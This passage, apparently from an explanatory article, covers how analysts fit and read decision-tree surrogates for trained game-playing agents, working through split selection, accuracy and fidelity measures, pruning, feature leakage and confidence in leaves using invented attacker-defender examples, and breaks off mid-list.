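# Decision trees as readable surrogates for learned agents in simulated games

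## What a surrogate tree is and what it is fitted to

A surrogate decision tree is a small branching set of yes-or-no questions that an analyst fits to the records of a more complicated system, as a readable stand-in for it. Analysts can use such trees to study simulated games between trained programs. Two programs play each other thousands of times, a computer logs every move and result, and the analyst wants to know what decides the games. Looking inside the programs helps little, because a modern game-playing program stores its rules of play in the numerical weights of a neural network, where nobody can read them.

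An agent is a program that observes a simulated world and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. For each state of the game, the policy gives either one action or a probability for each available action. Most of these agents get their policies from reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that bring in more reward. The simulation is the program that holds the rules of the world and works out what each action does. One run of the simulation from start to finish, such as one game, is an episode, and the total reward an agent collects in an episode is its return.

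*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the types of 40 pieces. Ataraxos learned by playing against itself in a simulator that processes millions of state updates a second, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. It then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Fast simulation makes records of play plentiful, but nothing in the process produces a description of how the program plays.

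In research on explaining machine learning, a surrogate is a simple, readable model that an analyst fits to imitate or summarise a system too complex to read directly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from an older, slightly different sense used in engineering, where a surrogate is a fast emulator of a slow simulation. Such an emulator maps the same inputs to roughly the same outputs and may be just as opaque as the original. Surrogate trees draw on both senses. They are meant to be read, but some stand in for one agent and others for an entire simulation with the agents inside it.

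Decision trees are the most common form of readable surrogate. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found 34 that build a readable surrogate of an agent's policy. Half of those, 17, use a decision tree, and nine use a graph, the next most common form. Only one of the 17, *MAVIPER* (2022), deals with several agents at once, so there is less work on games between agents than the popularity of trees suggests.

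### The parts of a tree

Take an invented game in which a courier tries to reach an exit before a guard catches it. Two trained agents play it 1,000 times from varied starting squares, and an analyst fits the following tree to the results:

- If the courier starts at most 4 squares from the exit, the courier wins (500 games, of which the courier won 94%).
- If the courier starts more than 4 squares from the exit and the guard starts more than 6 squares from it, the courier wins (300 games, of which the courier won 80%).
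- If the courier starts more than 4 squares from the exit and the guard starts at most 6 squares from it, the guard wins (200 games, of which the guard won 65%).

Each point in a tree is a node, which is either a question that divides the cases or a leaf, where the questions stop. This tree has two questions and three leaves. The test at a question node is its branch condition, which usually compares one feature (a measured property of the case, such as a distance) with one threshold. A leaf gives a prediction and the share of its cases that match the prediction. Depth is the largest number of branch conditions between the top of the tree and a leaf. This tree has a depth of 2, although the first rule needs only one condition. The fitting program tries candidate features and thresholds and keeps those that best separate the outcomes.

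A binary decision tree of depth $d$ can have up to $2^d$ leaves and $2^{d+1}-1$ nodes, so a tree of depth 7 can have up to 255 nodes. The trees used in practice are often smaller. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports trees trained at depth 7 that had 50.5 nodes on average after pruning removed superfluous branches.

A path through a decision tree can be easy to follow but explain little if the features it tests have no clear meaning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) traces a path for an agent that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The top condition is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. In the example state its value is 6.81, so the path goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00 and feature 11 is 11.71, below their thresholds of 1.97 and 20.08, so the path then goes left twice and ends at a leaf for action 7. Anybody can check these steps, but the 16 features are unnamed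 outputs of a neural network that compresses the screen, so the rule can't be read in terms of ghosts or pellets. *ReShap* lists giving the features a meaning as future work.

### Fitting to results or to moves

The courier tree is an outcome tree, meaning a decision tree that predicts who wins a simulated game. Each row of its data is one finished game. The same log holds the material for a quite different tree. If a game lasts 30 turns or so, the 1,000 games contain about 30,000 occasions on which the guard observed a state and made a move, and the analyst can fit a tree to those instead:

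- If the courier is within 3 squares, the guard steps towards the courier.
- If the courier is farther away than that and closer to the exit than the guard is, the guard steps towards the exit.
- If the courier is farther away than 3 squares and no closer to the exit than the guard is, the guard stays put.

An action tree predicts which action one agent takes in a given state, and so imitates that agent's policy.

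The two trees are easy to confuse because they have the same shape and come from the same games. The outcome tree shows when each side wins, given that these two agents are playing. Its first rule might hold because of the rules of the game, if four squares is too short a distance for any guard to close. It might also hold because the analyst happened to place the guard far away whenever the courier started near the exit, or because this particular guard is slow to react. The tree doesn't separate these causes. If the guard were retrained and nothing else changed, the threshold could drop from 4 squares to 2, even though the courier's policy stayed the same. The rule is therefore poor evidence that the courier's policy depends on the four-square mark, and it can't be relied on as advice for a different courier facing a different guard.

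The action tree predicts what the guard will do next. It might reveal a habit of waiting near the exit, but it can't show whether that habit wins or loses games, because it was not fitted to game results.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) notes that most books on reinforcement learning take the view of a single agent, with tasks such as planning for a robot or finding a path. A record of successes and failures in that setting depends on only one policy and its environment. In a two-player game, the record depends on both players' policies, and a tree fitted to outcomes cannot separate their contributions.

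Action trees also depend somewhat on the opponent, because the opponent helps decide which states come up, and a tree has little to go on in states the agent never visited. Qian and colleagues deliberately fit their trees to the visited states, to stay close to the agent's actual behaviour. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) go slightly beyond the visited states by grouping them into clusters, adding small random changes to the cluster centres, and querying the policy for its action at each altered state. This works because a policy returns an action for any state it is given, with very little computation. To learn who wins from a new starting position, however, the analyst has to play the game out, probably more than once, because the same start can end differently.

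Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) fit both kinds of tree in a small study, *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*. They built an 8-by-8 grid world in which an agent collects fuel pods and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it, partly at random. Their first tree uses only the starting state to predict whether the episode will succeed, so it is an outcome tree. Their second tree uses the state at every time step to predict what the agent is heading for next, such as the goal or the nearest fuel pod. This prediction is coarser than a single move, but the tree belongs with the action trees because it predicts what the agent does. They left failed episodes out of the second tree's data, so it describes the agent's behavior only in successful episodes. Saulières counts this work among the 17 tree surrogates of policies without separating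 its two trees, and readers can't tell from the word "surrogate" alone which kind of tree is meant.

The target of an outcome tree can also be a number. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) fits trees that predict the first player's payoff across 1,376 different games. (The "tree search" in that title is a planning method that samples possible continuations of a game, and has nothing to do with decision trees.)

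### What counts as a correct prediction

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the tree predicts what actually happened. The courier tree is right about 470, 240 and 130 games at its three leaves, or 840 games out of 1,000, which is 84%. That is only six points more than a tree with no questions that always predicts "courier", which would score 78% because the courier won 780 of the games.

Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each outcome, removes that advantage. The courier tree correctly classifies 710 of the 780 games that the courier won (91%) and 130 of the 220 that the guard won (59%), so its balanced accuracy is 75%. The tree with no questions gets 100% and 0%, which average to 50%.

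Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely in practice. Acharya and colleagues report 86.92% accuracy for their outcome tree but 65.86% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes. Overall accuracy cannot exceed the higher of those two accuracies, so the tree must have been right in at least 86.92% of the cases with the more common outcome. For the average to be 65.86%, it can have been right in at most 44.8% of the cases with the rarer one. Anyone who uses the tree to learn when the rarer outcome occurs is therefore relying on rules that miss most of those cases.

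A good tree can still have a middling score. Sokota and colleagues note that strong play in Stratego requires a good deal of randomness, and that competent players therefore beat top players more often than in chess. If the same starting position sometimes leads to a win and sometimes to a loss, no tree given only that position can predict every result. When 65% of the games in a leaf went one way, the split may reflect luck or a feature that the analyst forgot to include, and the analyst can't tell which from the percentage alone.

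Action trees need another measure. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the system it imitates. Write $\pi(s)$ for the agent's action in state $s$ and $\hat{\pi}(s)$ for the tree's. Over a set of states $S$, Qian and colleagues compute it as

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where the term after the sum is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. For continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, an exact match is too much to ask, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the two actions instead.

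Outcome trees and action trees need separate measures because they have different targets. An outcome tree is judged by whether it correctly predicts who won, regardless of what either agent would have predicted. (Ataraxos contains a network that forecasts results. An analyst could fit a tree to those forecasts and measure its fidelity to them, but a faithful copy of a wrong forecast is still wrong about the game.) An action tree is judged by whether it matches the agent's moves, including the bad ones, so if the guard makes a bad move and the tree predicts a good one, that counts as an error.

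Playing well and imitating well are therefore different achievements, as results from Qian and colleagues show for LunarLander, a task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states, but it collected only 45.6% of the agent's return when it flew the craft itself. A logistic regression, which picks actions by weighted sums of the features, matched the agent in only 73.0% of states but collected 198.4% of its return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent. For someone who wants to know what the agent does, fidelity matters more, because the regression could only fly so much better than the agent by behaving differently from it.

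Fidelity, like plain accuracy, can also be high simply because one action dominates. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* took a single action throughout, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that those results are uninformative.

### Trees that choose the moves

Some decision trees in this literature are the agent's policy rather than a surrogate for it. The tree receives the state, and the agent takes the action at the leaf it reaches. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), which presents software that answers queries about decision trees, allows for both cases. It explains that the percentage at a leaf is the tree's confidence in its prediction when the tree is itself the model, whereas in a surrogate it is the fidelity at that leaf, an estimate of how often the opaque model would give the same output.

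In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues argue for training the tree directly. Their method, SYMPOL, uses reinforcement learning to adjust the tree's features, thresholds and leaf actions, much as one would adjust a network's weights. It is more common to train a network first and then extract a tree from it, as the VIPER algorithm does in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Marton and colleagues object that training optimised the network rather than the extracted tree, and that the tree can play much worse. A bigger tree reduces the mismatch but is harder to read. They put VIPER's trees at 1,000 nodes, which is still practical for a computer to verify but too many for most people to read, and their own at about 50.

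A VIPER tree is a surrogate while the network plays the games and becomes a policy once it plays in the network's place, so how an analyst obtained a tree does not settle which kind it is. If the tree is the policy, the agent follows exactly the tree's rules, and the open question is how good they are. Each rule in a surrogate is only as reliable as the tree's fidelity in the states that rule covers, and even perfect agreement would not show that the network chooses its actions for similar reasons.

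Training a tree directly to play the game does not help explain an agent that already exists. Somebody who trained a small tree to play Stratego would learn how that tree plays, but nothing new about Ataraxos. Direct training may well be the cleaner solution for someone building a new agent.

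## How an outcome tree is fitted and read

An outcome tree describes the games that went into it, so an analyst has to decide which games to play before fitting the tree. The analyst picks the starting conditions to vary, such as the number of units on each side, and a range for each. Each combination of settings is called a design point. The simulation usually plays many games at each design point, because chance and the agents' randomness can change the result. The computer records the features and the winner of every game, and a fitting program grows a tree from these records. The analyst then prunes the tree and tests it on fresh games.

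In *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, Doss-Gollin (2026) teaches much the same procedure for flood defences. The analyst fixes a plan, such as raising a house by a metre, simulates it under many combinations of sea-level rise and storm frequency, and labels each run a success or a failure. A tree can then identify the conditions where failures are concentrated. Doss-Gollin warns that changing the definition of failure changes which conditions matter. The same problem arises in games that can end in a draw or run out of time. If the analyst counts a timeout as a win for the defender, the tree may identify conditions that make games slow rather than those that make the defender strong.

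### Choosing the games

An analyst can't separate the effects of two starting conditions that always change together. *Experimental Design for Simulation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a capture-the-flag game whose data fit three claims: that speed matters most, that stealth matters most, and that both matter equally. Only more data could settle which is right. If the fast teams in the records are exactly the stealthy ones, splitting the games by speed gives the same two groups as splitting them by stealth, so the two splits are equally good. The documentation for *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier*, part of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the program picks at random between equally good splits. The same records can therefore produce a tree about speed on one run and a tree about stealth on the next.

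Kesler, Lucas and Sanchez (2019), in *A Data Farming Analysis of a Simulation of Armstrong's Stochastic Salvo Model*, varied their starting conditions much more carefully. Their simulation has two fleets firing missiles at each other, with no learning agents, and 14 inputs describe the fleets and their weapons. They chose 5,120 design points, across which the correlation between any two inputs was around 0.01 or less, and ran 50,000 battles at each. The 256 million battles took less than half an hour on a desktop computer. This many repeats keeps the standard error of any estimated probability below 0.0023, so chance has very little effect on the estimates.

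Trained agents are usually slower, because a neural network chooses every move. At one second per game, 256 million games would take a single computer about eight years. The analyst therefore has to choose between more design points and more repeats of each one. More design points give the fitting program more places to put a threshold, but the analyst needs repeats to measure how much of the result is luck. If one side wins six of ten games from the same design point, no rule about starting conditions can predict more than six of them correctly. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, calls the features "inadequate" in this case.

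Repeats also let the analyst estimate the highest accuracy that any tree could reach from the starting conditions alone. The analyst counts the games won by the more frequent winner at each design point, adds up these counts, and divides by the total number of games. If this ceiling is 82%, a tree that scores 80% can be improved very little using the starting conditions alone. The estimate is somewhat too high when there are few repeats, because a majority among ten games is partly luck.

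Kesler and colleagues concentrated on battles that were not too one-sided, and they stress that their findings may not extend beyond the ranges they covered. The choice of ranges also affects the overall win rate. If an analyst adds many games with a tiny attacking force, the attacker's share of wins will fall even though neither agent plays differently.

### Choosing a question

In another invented game, an attacker with 11 to 20 units tries to capture a base whose sensors reach 1 to 10 squares. Ten unit counts and ten sensor ranges make 100 design points, and two trained agents play 10 games at each. The attacker wins 400 of the 1,000 games.

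The fitting program needs a measure of how mixed a group of games is, and the usual one is Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of the games in a group ended with outcome $k$, the guide scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* defines the impurity of the group as

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

With two outcomes and an attacker win share of $p$, this comes to $2p(1-p)$. It is 0 when one side won every game and 0.5 when each side won half. Here it is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, interpret this number as an error rate. Someone who picked a game at random and guessed its winner by drawing a label at random in the same 40 to 60 proportions would be wrong 48% of the time.

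Each candidate question compares one feature $j$ with one threshold $t$. It divides the $n$ games of a group into $n_L$ games at or below the threshold and $n_R$ games above it. The program picks the feature and threshold that give the lowest weighted average impurity:

$$(j^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{j,\,t}\left[\frac{n_L}{n}H_L + \frac{n_R}{n}H_R\right].$$

A threshold can fall in nine places among ten unit counts and in nine among ten sensor ranges, so there are 18 candidate questions. Suppose the best threshold for units is between 15 and 16, and the best for sensors is between 5 and 6 squares. The two questions compare as follows.

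| Question | Group | Games | Attacker wins | Impurity | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking units | 15 or fewer | 500 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| | 16 or more | 500 | 300 | 0.48 | |
| Sensor range | 5 squares or less | 500 | 275 | 0.495 | 0.435 |
| | 6 squares or more | 500 | 125 | 0.375 | |

The program chooses the question about units because 0.40 is lower than 0.435. It then repeats the process separately within each group.

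Among the 500 games with 16 or more units, sensor range turns out to matter a great deal. The attacker won 225 of the 250 games against short-range sensors (impurity 0.18) and 75 of the 250 against long-range ones (impurity 0.42). The weighted average is 0.30, down from 0.48. Among the 500 games with 15 or fewer units, the attacker won 50 of 250 at short range and 50 of 250 at long range. A question about sensors leaves the impurity there at 0.32, so the program has no use for it. If no other threshold helps enough either, that group becomes a leaf, and the finished tree gives three rules:

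- If the attacker has at most 15 units, the defender wins (500 games, of which the defender won 80%).
- If the attacker has more than 15 units and the defender's sensors reach at most 5 squares, the attacker wins (250 games, of which the attacker won 90%).
- If the attacker has more than 15 units and the defender's sensors reach more than 5 squares, the defender wins (250 games, of which the defender won 70%).

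The tree splits on sensor range in only one branch. This is how a tree shows an interaction, where one condition matters only in combination with another. The analyst didn't have to suspect the interaction in advance. A table of average win rates by sensor range would have shown 55% against 25%, but it would not have shown that the whole difference came from games with large attacking forces.

For two outcomes, the fall in impurity has a compact form, which Nakamura (2026) derives in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*. (CART, short for classification and regression trees, is the standard fitting method described here.) If $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the attacker's win shares in the two new groups, the decrease is

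$$2\,\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\,(p_L - p_R)^2.$$

For the question about units this gives $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.4^2 = 0.08$, as it should. A good question therefore needs a large difference in win share and two groups of reasonable size. Suppose the attacker won all 10 games from one unusual start. Separating those games from the other 990 would lower the impurity by only 0.007, even though the rule would predict the result of those 10 games perfectly. Fitting programs therefore tend to miss rare but decisive openings, and an analyst looking for them has to run more games from similar starts.

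Kesler and colleagues fitted their tree to one row per design point, with the average result as the target, and looked for splits that minimised the squared differences from each group's mean. The formula implies that fitting win rates this way gives the same splits as fitting single games, provided that every design point has the same number of games.

Therneau and Atkinson explain that programs avoid picking the question that removes the most wrong predictions because a useful question may not remove any. In their example, 80% of the cases belong to one class, and a question splits them into a group where 54% belong to that class and a group where all of them do. Both groups still get the same prediction, so the number of errors doesn't change, even though the question has isolated a set of cases with no exceptions. Gini impurity does reflect the improvement, falling from 0.32 to about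 0.22.

Quinlan used a different measure, information gain, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that a question removes. In the invented game, the question about units gains 0.12 bits and the question about sensors 0.07, so the question about units is again the better split. Therneau and Atkinson report that with two classes the measures nearly always lead to the same split, so it rarely matters which one a program uses.

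### What the three rules get right

The tree predicts the winner correctly in 400, 225 and 175 games at its three leaves, or 800 out of 1,000 (80%). Always predicting a defender win would be right 60% of the time. The tree correctly predicts 575 of the defender's 600 wins (96%) but only 225 of the attacker's 400 (56%), so its balanced accuracy is about 76%. The attacker wins it misses are 100 games won with small forces and 75 won against long-range sensors.

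Doss-Gollin describes a single rule by its density and coverage. Density is the share of cases under the rule that have the outcome of interest, and coverage is the share of all cases with that outcome that fall under the rule. The rule "the attacker wins with more than 15 units against short-range sensors" has a density of 90% and a coverage of 56%. Treating it as the explanation of attacker wins confuses density with coverage, because 44% of those wins fall outside the rule.

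When an outcome is rare, a leaf's label can also hide a raised risk, so the share of the leaf's runs that had the outcome is more useful. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* fits a tree to 882 runs of a published simulation with inputs such as the price and supply of biomass. Only 89 runs, about 10%, had the outcome of interest. One of the eight leaves holds 84 runs, of which 54 had that outcome, so a majority label would mark it correctly. Another leaf holds 46 runs, of which 20 had it. A majority label would mark this leaf as safe, even though the outcome was more than four times as common there as in the runs overall.

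Some programs can give the rarer outcome extra weight during fitting, and scikit-learn recommends balancing the classes so that the common one doesn't dominate. Weighting changes the printed shares. With balanced weights, each attacker win in the invented game would count for 1.25 and each defender win for 0.83, and the leaf for small forces would show an attacker share of 27%, although the attacker won 20% of those games. An analyst quoting win rates should use the raw counts.

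### Counting nodes

A tree with no questions has one leaf. Each added question replaces one leaf with a question node that has two leaves under it, so the tree gains one leaf. A binary tree with $L$ leaves therefore has $L-1$ questions and $2L-1$ nodes in total. The tree for the invented game has 3 leaves, 2 questions and 5 nodes.

A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves and 7 questions, or 15 nodes. Each leaf gives one rule, so a 15-node tree has eight rules. Trees with the same number of nodes can have rules of different lengths. With eight leaves, every rule has three conditions if the tree is balanced, but the longest rules have seven conditions if the tree has depth 7 and each question splits off one leaf.

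More leaves also mean fewer games behind each rule. If 1,000 games are spread evenly over 8 leaves, each leaf has 125 games. Over the 64 leaves of a full tree of depth 6, each would have about 16. According to scikit-learn's guide, each extra level doubles the number of cases needed to fill the tree.

A question may be worth keeping even if both leaves under it carry the same label. Therneau and Atkinson show a tree for 168 patients in cardiac arrest that predicts whether paramedics can revive them. One question separates 33 patients, 2 of whom were revived, from 100 patients, none of whom were. Both leaves predict failure, but a reader would want to know that the revival rates differ. A reader who needs only the predicted winner can merge such leaves to get a shorter list of rules.

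### Limits on size

By default, scikit-learn grows a tree until every leaf is pure or can't be divided. In the invented game, the tree could end up with 100 leaves, one for each design point, and 199 nodes in total. Each leaf would hold 10 games. The tree would score very well on the games used to fit it, because its rules would reflect who happened to win at each setting. Analysts can prevent this overfitting in several ways, each with a different effect on the rules.

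A maximum depth limits the number of conditions in any rule. With a maximum depth of 1, the invented tree would keep only the question about units. It would predict an attacker win for every large force, with a share of 60%, and its accuracy would drop to 70%. The limit is the same on every branch, so it can cut off a useful question on one branch while allowing a nearly useless one on another. The guide suggests starting at depth 3 to get a feel for the data, then increasing the depth.

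A minimum number of cases per leaf ensures that every rule is based on a decent sample. The version of CART documented in EMA Workbench's *cart* requires each leaf to hold at least 5% of the cases by default. With that setting, a condition that holds in only 2% of games can't get its own rule, however decisive it is, and the program may shift a threshold just to bring enough games into a leaf. A minimum number of cases for splitting a node is a weaker safeguard, because a program that may split any group of 100 or more can still split 100 cases into 99 and 1.

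Analysts often combine these limits. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits trees for a different purpose, to predict when single neurons activate in a network trained on the board game Othello. It uses 6,000 games, a depth of 4, and a minimum of 100 cases to split a node and 50 in each leaf. Acharya and colleagues combined a maximum depth with a minimum decrease in impurity for their grid world.

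A minimum decrease in impurity removes questions that barely separate the outcomes. In scikit-learn, the decrease for a node with $n$ of the $N$ games in the whole data set is

$$\frac{n}{N}\left(H - \frac{n_L}{n}H_L - \frac{n_R}{n}H_R\right).$$

The factor $n/N$ makes the same improvement count for less in a small group. In the invented tree, the question about units gives a decrease of 0.08. The question about sensors, which sits below it, gives $0.5 \times (0.48 - 0.30) = 0.09$, even though it applies to only half of the games. If the analyst requires a decrease of at least 0.082, the program rejects the question about units and stops at the top of the tree, so it never tests the question about sensors, which would have met the threshold.

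Cost-complexity pruning avoids this trap by growing a large tree first and cutting it back afterwards. It looks for the smaller tree $T$ that minimises

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $|T|$ is the number of leaves, $\alpha$ is a penalty per leaf, and $R(T)$ measures how badly the tree fits. Traditionally $R(T)$ is the error rate, but scikit-learn uses the weighted impurity of the leaves. That impurity is 0.31 for the invented tree with three leaves, 0.40 with only the question about units, and 0.48 with no questions. At a penalty of 0.082 the totals are 0.556, 0.564 and 0.562, so both questions stay. Once the penalty passes 0.085, a single leaf becomes the cheapest option and both questions go at once. The version with only the question about units never comes out best, because most of that question's value lies in what it makes possible.

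Pruning merges leaves from the bottom up, so rules lose their last conditions while the conditions above them keep their thresholds. The analyst still has to choose the penalty. Therneau and Atkinson describe the standard way, cross-validation:

1. Divide the cases into, say, ten parts.
2. Leave out one part, grow a tree on the other nine, and prune it at each of several penalties.
3. Count the errors that each pruned tree makes on the part left out.
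4. Repeat this for every part, and add up the errors for each penalty.

As trees grow, the error total often drops steeply at first, stays flat for a while, and then slowly rises. Chance mostly determines which tree on the flat stretch scores best. Therneau and Atkinson therefore suggest taking the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. This suits an analyst who wants to read the tree, since it shortens the list of rules and loses hardly any accuracy.

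In another example, the right answer is known. A faulty display shows a digit with seven lights, each correct 90% of the time, while 17 other lights flicker at random. The pruned tree fitted to 200 simulated readings has ten splits, none of which uses a random light. This is encouraging for simulated games, where analysts tend to record many features unrelated to the result. But pruning can only remove splits, and some simple patterns can't be expressed without a large tree.

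### Which features to record

Starting conditions are the safest features because they come before everything else in the game. Acharya and colleagues' outcome tree uses only the starting state and could draw on 132 features of it, including positions, distances, and comparisons between distances. Finding out whether changing a starting condition would change the winner requires experiments that intervene on the game.

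Events during play, such as losing a unit before turn 10, usually predict the winner better than starting conditions do. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014) describes a program for general game playing, in which a player is given the rules of an unfamiliar game and must work out how to play it. The program analyzes records of games against itself to find facts associated with winning or losing, such as a certain square holding an x. Each fact has a win ratio, and a decision tree uses the facts to classify any position by its likely outcome. Such a tree can suggest sub-goals that a tree fitted to starting conditions would not.

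Events are harder to interpret, however, because they happen after both agents have been playing for a while. Losing a unit early may cause the defeat, or it may only show that the agent was already in trouble. Later events resemble the result more closely. *Real-time eSports Match Result Prediction* (2017) uses minute-by-minute data to predict the winners of matches in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five human players. Before one match, the system gave one team an advantage, and by the seventh minute, long before the match ended, it was almost 100% confident. At that point, a rule about the state of play mostly describes a lead one team already has.

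End-of-game totals are an extreme case of this. *Action2Score* (2022) surveys work on predicting esports results, including one model that reached 85% accuracy five minutes into live matches and another that reached 99.81% from post-match information. The models used different data, so their accuracies can't be compared exactly, but the higher figure isn't impressive, because totals such as kills and gold keep accumulating until the match is over, and winning is largely a matter of accumulating them.

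Suppose the attacker in the invented game wins by destroying every defending unit, and the analyst records how many defending units are left at the end. The fitting program will choose the question of whether any are left, because the answer separates the outcomes perfectly. The attacker wins all 400 games in which no defending units are left, and the defender wins the other 600. The weighted impurity is zero and the accuracy is 100%, so the program adds no questions about attacking units or sensors. The tree restates the victory condition, which the analyst already knew, and leaves out the rules that were worth finding.

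This is a form of leakage, in which a model's inputs contain information about the answer that a fair test would withhold. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models no longer did substantively better than decades-old logistic regression.

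Some leaks are less obvious than the victory condition. The total number of turns can reveal the winner if the attacker tends to win quickly or not at all. A feature such as "units lost by turn 10" has no value in games that ended on turn 8, and scikit-learn's trees can send all cases with missing values down one branch. If the attacker wins most short games, the missing value itself predicts the result. An analyst can guard against these leaks by choosing a moment in the game, using only what was known by then, and restricting the tree to games still in progress. If each game contributes several rows, one for each minute, all of its rows must go into either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise the tree can classify a test row by its similarity to neighbouring minutes of the same game.

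### How far to trust a leaf

The leaf for attacker wins has a share of 90% in 250 games. If these were independent games that the analyst had set aside in advance, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would be

$$0.90 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{250}} \approx 0.90 \pm 0.037,$$

or about 86% to 94%. A leaf with 9 wins in 10 games has the same share, but its interval runs from about 60% to 98% (by Wilson's method, since the simple formula goes above 100% in so small a sample). A printed tree that gives shares without case counts leaves out half of what a reader needs.

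The interval is for the average over all the settings in the leaf. This leaf covers five unit counts and five sensor ranges, or 25 design points. The attacker may win nearly always with 20 units against one-square sensors, and much less often with 16 units against five-square sensors. A tree gives one number for the whole region and a different one past the threshold, even if the real win rate changes gradually. For example, in the tree of Kesler and colleagues, one side loses 2.6 ships on average when each enemy ship fires two missiles, and 6.8 when it fires three or four. The 6.8 is an average over both missile counts and everything else that varied. The same output shows that 35% of the design points fall on the low side, which reflects the choice of settings and not how often such battles would occur.

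A more serious problem is that the fitting program chose the leaf because its games looked one-sided. Nakamura's counting formula gives 3,990 candidate splits at the top of a tree with ten features, 400 cases, no repeated values and groups as small as one case. The best of so many is likely to look good even if no feature matters. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured the effect for trees that predict a number. They simulated 2,000 data sets at each of three signal strengths and checked how often ordinary 90% intervals contained the true mean of a region the tree had picked. The intervals did so 91.0% of the time with a strong signal, 88.7% with a medium signal and 35.8% with no signal.

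Nakamura's test corrects for the search without new data. It compares the observed result with other arrangements of wins and losses that would have led the program to the same split. The test is valid but often misses real differences. In simulations with 400 cases, two groups at the third level of the tree differed by 40 percentage points. When the tree reached the intended split, the test detected this difference 51% to 71% of the time. The tree often did not reach that split, so it reached the split and the test detected the difference in only 11% to 21% of the data sets.

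Analysts of simulated games have an easier solution. Neufeld and colleagues describe sample splitting, in which analysts use one part of the data to choose a question and the other part to answer it, and a simulator can generate the second part on demand. Suppose the two agents play another 1,000 games at the same 100 design points, and the analyst runs these through the finished tree without refitting it. If the attacker wins 110 of the 500 games with small forces, 215 of the 250 in the favourable leaf and 85 of the remaining 250, the tree's accuracy is 77% and its balanced accuracy is about 73%. The attacker's win rate in the favourable leaf falls from 90% to 86%, with an interval of roughly 82% to 90%. The analyst should report these new figures. To claim that the rule also holds between the chosen settings, the analyst should use new design points for the new games.

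An analyst can use fresh games to test the tree's questions as well as its shares. The guide warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree, and a good score for one tree doesn't rule that out. The analyst can check by fitting a new tree to each of several fresh batches and comparing them. If every tree first asks about the number of attacking units but the threshold varies between 13 and 17, the size of the force matters in these games, but the exact figure of 15 units deserves little weight.

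## What mathematics says about small trees

A tree can have the same splits each time it is refitted to a new batch of games and still miss the rule that decides those games. Some rules that can be stated in a few words of English need dozens of nodes when each split compares a single feature with a threshold.

### Comparisons and counts

Suppose two forces, A and B, each have between 1 and 10 units, and A wins exactly when it has more units than B. There are 100 possible settings, and A wins in 45 of them. If each split in a tree compares the size of one force with a fixed number, each leaf covers a range of values for A and a range for B, which form a rectangle on a 10-by-10 grid. The tree is exact only if no rectangle contains both wins for A and other results.

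Ten of the settings are ties, which A does not win. Each tie needs its own leaf, because a leaf with both 3 against 3 and 7 against 7 would also contain 7 against 3, which A wins. A's nine narrowest wins, from 2 against 1 up to 10 against 9, also need a leaf each, because a leaf with both 3 against 2 and 7 against 6 would contain 3 against 6, which A loses. A tie and a win can't share a leaf either, so an exact tree has at least 19 leaves.

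Nineteen leaves are enough. The tree first tests whether B has 10 units, in which case A can't win. If not, it tests whether A has 10 units, in which case A wins. Otherwise, the same problem remains with at most 9 units a side. Nine such rounds produce 18 leaves, and the remaining case of 1 unit against 1 adds the nineteenth. Including its 18 tests, the tree has 37 nodes. For forces of up to $n$ units, the same argument gives $2n-1$ leaves, or 199 when $n$ is 100.

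If the analyst also records the difference $A-B$, one test is enough, whether $A-B > 0$. The resulting tree has 3 nodes and is exact for forces of any size.

An analyst who records only A and B and stops at depth 2 can get at most 88 of the 100 settings right. One tree that does so has four rules:

- If A has at most 5 units and B at most 2, A wins (10 settings, 7 of them correct).
- If A has at most 5 units and B more than 2, A does not win (40 settings, 37 correct).
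- If A has more than 5 units and B at most 7, A wins (35 settings, 32 correct).
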